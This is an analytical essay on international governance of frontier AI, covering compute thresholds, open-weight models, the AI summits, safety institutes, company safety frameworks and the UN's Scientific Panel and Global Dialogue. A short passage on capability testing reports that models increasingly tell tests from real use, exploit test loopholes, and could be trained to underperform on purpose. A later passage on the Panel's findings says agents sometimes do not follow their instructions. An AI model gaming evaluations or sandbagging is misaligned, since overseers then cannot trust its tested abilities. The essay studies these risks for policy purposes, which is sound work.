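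Further training is also harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so its chips spend much of their time doing the same work as chips that serve customers. A meter that can distinguish pretraining from serving customers may therefore miss reinforcement learning. Extra computation while a model is answering is not training, so a state could stay within the rule, give its model a hundred times as much computing power for each question, and get results that once required a larger model.

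### Models that anyone can download

A state may not need to train a model in secret. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them. The best of these models are months behind the best closed ones.

Suppose downloadable models trail the best closed models by six months, and a state wants to match the best closed model available when it starts training. A secret run on 10,000 H100s would take 290 days, so the state could download an equally good model before its own run finished. This makes slow, well-hidden cheating less tempting than the arithmetic alone suggests, but only because the capability has already spread to everyone else. Even inspectors who verify every data centre have no influence over a model that people have copied onto their own machines.

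An agreement meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore need a rule about releasing weights as well as one about training. Reports of large training runs would mainly serve as a warning, giving governments time to test a model before its developer published the weights. If open-weight models follow the best closed models by only a few months, governments would have to test quickly.

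### Compute is only a proxy for danger

A compute threshold is a convenient proxy for danger because developers can estimate compute in advance, and more of it has usually meant more capability. But a specialised biology model could be dangerous at a small fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP, while a much larger weather model might be harmless.

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. An agreement could set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers agreed duties, and require tests at regular points during training. If a test at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, stricter duties would apply immediately, even though the training run was still below the reporting threshold. A larger model without such abilities could go ahead with less supervision.

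Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer might deliberately train a model to do badly on the tests, or submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Inspectors could detect a substitution by comparing a code calculated from the tested model's weights with one calculated from the weights of the model in use, but they have no equally reliable way to prove that a model lacks a particular ability.

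An international body would still need the compute threshold as a reason to investigate. Testers can examine only the models they know about, and a state that had hidden a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be very unlikely to submit the resulting model for testing.

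## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Since 2023, governments have coordinated on frontier AI mainly at summits, where they take on no legal duties that inspectors could check. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have each held one since. The United States and China both signed the governments' main text at the first and fourth summits, but they did not both sign at the second or third.

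| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Dangers of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, with the EU and the African Union | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
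| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, later 89 and two | Signed | Signed | Growth and access |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Both leading AI powers signed the Bletchley Declaration (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). The signatories recognised that frontier AI posed dangers including misuse, problems of control and cyber attacks. Six weeks earlier, only two speakers at the General Debate had talked plainly about loss of control.

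The signatories asked little of companies. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, a blog post, quotes them as saying that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities, but did not require them to publish anything.

On the second day a smaller group discussed how governments and companies could test models together. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but not China. China has signed three of the four summit declarations, but most of the practical work on testing has continued without it.

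Six months later in Seoul, governments signed a declaration calling for compatible national rules and more safety institutes. China did not sign it, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* counts 27 countries and the EU in a wider group that also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither of the next two summits produced such thresholds. Sixteen AI companies made the most specific promises in Seoul, agreeing to write their own thresholds.

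### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, the environment and public uses of AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in AI in France. US Vice-President J.D. Vance tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as White House official Michael Kratsios later put it, according to the American technology news site MeriTalk. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, which Britain had started the summits to discuss.

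Within days, however, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The United States and Britain were again among the endorsers of the summit declaration at New Delhi. On 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two organisations endorsed the text, which "did not include any concrete commitments", according to an Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) overstates the number of countries in its headline, because two of the 91 endorsers were the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

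One of the declaration's seven pillars is "secure and trusted AI", and the others concern economic growth, science, training, efficiency and wider access to AI. On safety, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of learning more about security. Some companies and governments made voluntary side commitments, including one to develop better tests of AI in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. No government endorsed the red lines that campaigners had hoped for in New Delhi.

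Iran, Russia, China and the United States could all sign the text because it required nothing of them, and its preference for voluntary measures suited the Trump administration. The long list of signatories is therefore not evidence that agreement on AI risk had grown since Bletchley. But the attention to access did change whose concerns the summits addressed. At the 2023 General Debate, Indonesia and Nicaragua had asked for a share of the technology, and few countries like them attended Bletchley.

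Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports a budget of about six million francs and two priorities: AI as a source of innovation and well-being, and the reliable and responsible use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will oversee the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, according to The National, an Emirati newspaper.

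### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio's team had an interim version ready for Seoul and published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Its advisory panel had nominees from the UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries, including China but not the United States.

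The process behind the International AI Safety Report is close to the commission on frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, but governments have much less control over the report than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Nominated experts give technical feedback, and Yoshua Bengio has final responsibility for the text. Governments don't have to approve it line by line, which makes the work faster but the findings easier to ignore.

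The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. It explains, for example, that testing models before release has become less reliable, but it does not advise governments on whether to delay a release when tests are inconclusive. This restraint probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part, and leaves the hardest decisions to them. The report calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

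The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, while the first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio says the narrower scope helps the report complement other work, including that of the UN's new Scientific Panel.

Even a yearly report can be out of date within months. A few months after the second edition came out in February, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A minister who relied on that edition would have missed some of the year's most important evidence on cyber attacks.

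### The network of safety institutes

Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the first safety institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that the members agree on good safety practices, starting with what a company's safety framework should contain.

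The network's members have mostly worked on testing methods instead. After a first trial at the launch, they tested models in several languages, then AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the agent tests, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The aim was to improve the tests, and companies did not have to pass them to release a product.

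Shared testing methods matter because small differences in procedure can change the result. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts at a hacking task. An institute that allows one attempt has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while an institute that allows ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The two could give their governments opposite advice about the same model. An international capability threshold would mean little until testers agreed on details such as the number of attempts.

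In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an article from the digital policy project CADE, describes the change as a move towards measurement and away from a narrower focus on safety frameworks. Adan and colleagues had wanted the network to take up those frameworks.

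Britain is coordinating the network in 2026, and the United States remains a member with its own aims. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the American standards agency that houses CAISI, describes those aims as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims make it unlikely that China will be invited to join.

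In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed, among other things, that testers should decide in advance what they want to measure, report their uncertainty and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not agreed on how much testers should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model.

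Their first full guidance document followed in July, twenty months after the launch. It explains how to run existing automated tests. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the document leaves out: tests of agents, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. An inspector enforcing a capability threshold would need nearly all of these. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to work on agents next.

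### What companies did after Seoul

The sixteen companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached that level. If safeguards could not bring the risk down, the company would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Four more companies joined later.

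The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept their promise by the February 2025 deadline. The research organisation METR did another count in December 2025. The table draws on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| What the company had published | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | 12 |
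| Measures to stop theft of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Only two in five signatories had written down when they would stop developing a model, though this was the strongest part of the pledge. The eight companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the other five, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai and the French company Mistral still had no published framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, had never signed the pledge.

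The published frameworks were also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so strict criteria alone do not explain the low scores. But the scores measure what companies have written, and some may do more in practice than they promise.

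Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. Several companies also judged their risks relative to those of competitors. If two companies each promise to keep a safeguard only as long as the other does, either one can end both commitments by dropping it.

Some companies have also found ways around their own rules. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project reports that xAI said in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 per cent, saying the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

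OpenAI's case was less clear. In February 2026 it released a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability, which seemed to require safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI said its rule was ambiguous and applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Outside critics thought the rule was clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

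That month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said it had put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable judgement as a result. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause pledges. The eight companies in the last row of METR's table were these four and Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia, which the Future of Life Institute does not grade.

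Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objects that the institute's grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards. Both are fair reasons to give the letter grades less weight, but they do not affect the count of companies that have published a framework, on which METR and the institute agree.

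### The argument over voluntary summits

The summits' supporters can point to their speed. Within about six months of Bletchley, Bengio's team had an interim report and sixteen companies had signed common commitments. UN diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for far longer without opening formal treaty talks. The summits also brought in the companies, which have most of the expertise and all the unreleased models. Several agreed to let Britain's institute test models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Securing that access by treaty might have taken years.

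Critics reply that a company can withdraw such access, or break any other promise, when it becomes inconvenient. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that formal regulation would have to back them up. That has begun to happen with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, which both use safety frameworks of the kind that companies promised in Seoul. A voluntary promise can therefore be a step towards a binding rule.

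Its weaknesses can also carry over into law. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the company largely decides what the framework contains, and $1 million is very little to a company with billions in revenue. According to Brittney Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with the law shortly before it took effect.

Outsiders can at least measure how well companies keep public promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined sixteen companies' pledges to the US government and found that early signatories tended to score better, perhaps because signing early improves behaviour or only because careful companies sign first. The study recommends clearly defined promises and ways for the public to verify them, both of which were largely missing in Seoul.

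The deeper problem is competition. Anthropic's chief scientist said it made no sense to keep promises alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". The Seoul commitments could have helped, because the main American rivals made the same promise on the same day. But each set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance, so none had much reason to trust that the others would stop.

Another complaint is that too few countries are included, as only about one UN member in seven signed at Bletchley. This criticism largely no longer applies to the summits, since about 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). But the network still has only ten members, including just one from Africa (Kenya) and none from Latin America. A small group of experienced testers can probably agree on technical methods faster, but countries outside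 it will have less reason to trust the results.

A change of government in Washington explains more of the summits' loss of focus on safety than the admission of more countries does. The network of safety institutes took "safety" out of its name without admitting any new members, which is evidence against expansion as the cause. The summit format made the shift easier, since each host chooses a new theme and no standing rules oblige it to follow up the last summit's promises, such as the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. A permanent organisation would have a written remit that one host could not replace, although its most powerful members could still refuse to fund it or ignore its work.

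## The UN's advisory body, scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly gave two new AI bodies written remits. The summits have no written remit that binds the next host. The Scientific Panel assesses the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss it. Neither can require companies or states to do anything. The Advisory Body had proposed both, and it also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one.

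### The Advisory Body and the agency it did not recommend

Guterres set up the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members worked for OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and governments. They served in a personal capacity, so their report did not bind their employers.

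That report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group. The count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state had adopted. It therefore shows exclusion from the smaller groups, where rich countries did most of their work on frontier AI, but not from all international discussion.

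The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange where standards bodies could agree on common definitions of terms they already used, such as "fairness" and "safety". To help poorer countries, it proposed a network for training and other capacity-building, a global fund and a framework for AI data. It also recommended a small AI office close to the Secretary-General to connect the other six.

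The advisory body did not recommend an agency with inspectors. Some of the people consulted had objected that such an agency would have no treaty to enforce, and the body's members preferred a "light, agile structure" that governments could set up without a treaty. But they also wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

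This was a reasonable position in 2024, when there was less evidence of severe harm from frontier models than there is now. But the Advisory Body set no threshold for "more serious" and made nobody responsible for deciding when it had been reached. The two bodies that states later created cannot decide this either. The Scientific Panel can report that risks have grown but may not recommend an agency, and the Global Dialogue can discuss an agency but may not negotiate one. Governments would have to raise the question themselves, as some began to do in September 2026.

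### What states kept and what they dropped

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology in general, on 22 September 2024, three days after the United Nations (2024) released the Advisory Body's report. Diplomats had negotiated most of the Compact before they saw the final recommendations, but an interim version had been available since December 2023. States promised in the Compact to create the panel and the dialogue but left the details for later.

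Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on those details, which took most of the following year. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Global Dialogue. The table shows what became of each recommendation in the two texts.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Outcome |
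|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A yearly report, quarterly digests and urgent reports on new risks | Agreed | Created, with a yearly report and other briefs as the Panel sees fit | Survived |
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, where states could also share serious AI incidents | Agreed, with no set frequency | Created, with one meeting a year and no incident sharing among its seven themes | Weakened |
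| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and a search for gaps | Asked standards bodies to work together | Nothing | Dropped as a UN body |
| Capacity development network | Linked centres for training and expertise | Promised partnerships | A theme for discussion | Weakened |
| Global fund | Money for computing power, data and skills | Asked Guterres for voluntary financing options | Nothing | Weakened |
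| Global data framework | Common principles for AI data | Asked for a UN working group on data governance | Nothing | Weakened |
| AI office | A small office for AI alone | Asked for a proposal for an office covering all digital technology | Nothing | Absorbed into a broader office |

States accepted the two proposals that cost little and were not binding, but they were much slower to offer money. Guterres was still pressing for a global fund in July 2026, almost two years after the Advisory Body proposed it, although he announced a UN-supported capacity-building network that month.

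The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in 2025 in place of the AI office, and it now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The UN's work on AI still needs much more coordination. A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that UN bodies had 623 initiatives in AI capacity-building, and that only 87 involved more than one body, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

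The resolution also excludes military AI from both bodies' work, although leaders at the 2023 General Debate had been more willing to call for law on autonomous weapons than on any other AI issue. The exclusion probably made consensus easier, and diplomats already discuss these weapons elsewhere. But it leaves an awkward gap, because a bank, a criminal or an army can use the same model to find flaws in software.

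Developing countries did not get everything they wanted. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not given up its demands for capacity-building and a real part in AI governance. The European Union cared most about the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The two priorities were compatible in August 2025, when neither body had yet needed to choose what to work on.

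### How the Scientific Panel works

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 seats. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the UN's International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN digital office reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly, which appointed them to three-year terms ending on 11 February 2029.

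The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight members are from Africa, whereas the network of safety institutes has one African member out of ten. Americans and Chinese hold a tenth of the seats, although their countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters. This balance gives the Panel a better claim to speak for the world than any earlier group of AI experts had, but it also means that few members come from countries where they could see frontier development first-hand.

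Each Panel member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Governments do not approve the Panel's text. Staff from several UN agencies help prepare it, and three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the content. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for contributions it says it could not have done its work without. Voluntary funding spares the Panel a yearly fight over the UN budget, but losing one or two of these donors could hurt it badly.

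Not everyone accepts that the Panel is independent. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a critique by Tucker, Dignum and others, titled in part "does not establish its independence", of the Panel's first report. The report lists members by country, not employer, and Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that some come from the private sector and from governments. Readers have to look up each member to find out which ones work for companies that the Panel is assessing.

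### The vote to appoint it

The United States had allowed resolution 79/325 to pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The quotations are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

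The Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour.

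The Panel has no power to regulate AI and is not allowed to recommend that others do so, so the American complaint that the UN was trying to regulate AI does not fit it. The complaint makes more sense as an objection to what might come next, since scientific panels have sometimes helped lead to treaties. A government that wants no global rules on AI has a reason to oppose even a harmless first step towards them.

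Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Members' promise to refuse instructions gives only partial protection. A scientist who lives under an authoritarian government, or works for an AI company, may know what would displease that government or employer without being told.

Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

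### What the first report found

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half.

Parts of the report show signs of haste. The summary states that more than 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the actual finding, given in a later chapter, is that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The error has no bearing on frontier AI, but small errors can do lasting damage to a scientific body. In 2007 the climate panel wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and its opponents used the mistake against it for years.

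The Panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The companies design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

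Developers in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models, so they make most of the decisions about safeguards and when to release a model. The report gives the example of Anthropic, which decided that its Mythos model's ability to find software flaws was too dangerous for general release and chose who could use it. This looks responsible, but countries outside the chosen group had no say in the decision, and some of them run the same vulnerable software.

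The report's most original material covers countries and languages that earlier assessments neglected. AI developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A safety institute that tests a model only in English could therefore approve one that will help a criminal who asks in another language.

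Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw growing agreement on AI risks across international meetings, partly because the Panel and the International AI Safety Report identify similar problems. This overlap is weaker confirmation than two separate reports would usually provide, because Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the Panel. The Panel also cites the earlier report repeatedly, including for its account of the "evidence dilemma" that governments face.

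### How the Panel handles disagreement

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It does not record who disagreed or about what. The Panel mentions a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but it does not explain how members settled their disputes, although Britain had asked it to publish that.

Ressa described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, she said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. This makes the warnings that remained more credible, because members from 37 countries accepted them. It also means the report may understate dangers that only some members took seriously, and a reader cannot tell which ones.

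The Panel is much more open about disagreement between studies. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity range from less than 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Employment has fallen by about 15 per cent among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, though two countries are a small basis for that conclusion.

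It also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence. One is how much AI would help a terrorist cause a pandemic. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Another is whether rules on AI work. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their users rarely measure the effects. As a result, nobody can yet show the designers of an oversight body which existing rules are worth copying.

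### Evidence without recommendations

The resolution requires the Panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the report did not say whether an international body should examine models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and harm the Panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no recommendations.

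The Panel did not fully keep to this rule. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and that a complete ban on generative AI for minors would conflict with its useful applications in schools and healthcare. It also called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments and developers. Most readers would call these policy opinions, and the last one favours the organisation that hosts the Panel. They are mild, and a report without any such judgements might be unreadable, but governments that distrust the Panel can quote them against it.

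A stricter reading of the rule would also have drawbacks. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the Panel could publish the evidence, explain how reliable the tests were, and describe the probable effects of a delay, a licence or a ban on releasing the weights. But it could not say that governments should choose any of these, even if all 40 members thought so.

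The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Before then, the Panel plans to publish shorter briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It also intends to consult outside experts, which it had little time to do in 2026. The brief on governance instruments could be the most useful for assessing proposals for an oversight body, if the Panel can find enough evidence to compare the instruments.

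### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, gives more than 4,200 participants from over 170 countries. By either count, far more states took part than the 28 that signed at Bletchley.

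Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the two co-chairs, wanted the meeting to "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to the ITU. The governments that drew up the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945 had mandates to negotiate a treaty. The delegates in Geneva had no draft text and no authority to agree on one.

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers partly avoided this by dividing much of the discussion into four themes (opportunities, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights), each co-chaired by a government and a non-government representative. But the programme also included long sessions of national statements, and the list of speakers ran over into the second day.

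Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the country as absent, which is literally wrong. Its broader point is fair, because the country with most of the world's frontier developers attended at a low level while others sent ministers and presidents. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

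In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments may still care about safety, but most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate. They do have hospitals, schools and companies that could use AI, so capacity is the problem they can act on.

The co-chairs' summary found "emerging convergence" in four areas:

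- AI has great promise if countries weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights throughout a system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, but it did not get its own point in the summary. None of the four points mentions testing frontier models or losing control of AI, although the Panel had presented findings on both topics the day before the meeting ended. The summary is only the co-chairs' account of what they heard, and no government negotiated it or has to accept it.

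The Dialogue could not have decided more. The UN says it "is not a negotiating forum", so it can't adopt a standard, order a test or open treaty talks. The UN presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. That argument has some merit, because small delegations often struggle in negotiations, and governments may discuss problems more frankly when nobody will hold them to the wording. But it also lets a country attend every year and praise international cooperation without changing anything it does.

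Guterres also presented his own initiatives at the event, including a pledge on child safety and a call for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The UN listed more than 350 voluntary commitments, announcements and projects from governments, companies and others. As with the Seoul commitments, their value will depend on whether anyone checks that they are carried out.

The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea's president had asked in 2023 for a UN organisation to set rules on digital ethics. Later meetings are less certain. The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the Assembly had authorised only one more meeting.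 States can extend the Dialogue when they review the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027.

### Does shared science lead states to act?

The Advisory Body named two older bodies with very different records as precedents for the Panel. One was the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which reported in 1958 and 1962 on fallout from nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The other was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about a climate convention in 1992, but annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

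Both outcomes also had causes other than science. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened the leaders who signed the test ban. They gave up little by signing, because they could keep developing weapons by testing underground, and three governments had carried out nearly all the tests. Cutting emissions, by contrast, means changing energy, transport and farming in almost every country. Frontier AI involves few actors, as nuclear testing did, but restraint would require them to give up a lot, as cutting emissions does. On that comparison, scientific agreement might help more than it has with climate change, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

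The IPCC has influenced governments' promises more than their actions. In 2015, governments asked it to study a warming limit of 1.5°C. Its 2018 report found that meeting the limit would require net zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, and many governments then adopted that date as a target. A comparable result for AI would be an agreed measure of when a model becomes dangerous, which participants at the Seoul summit promised but never produced.

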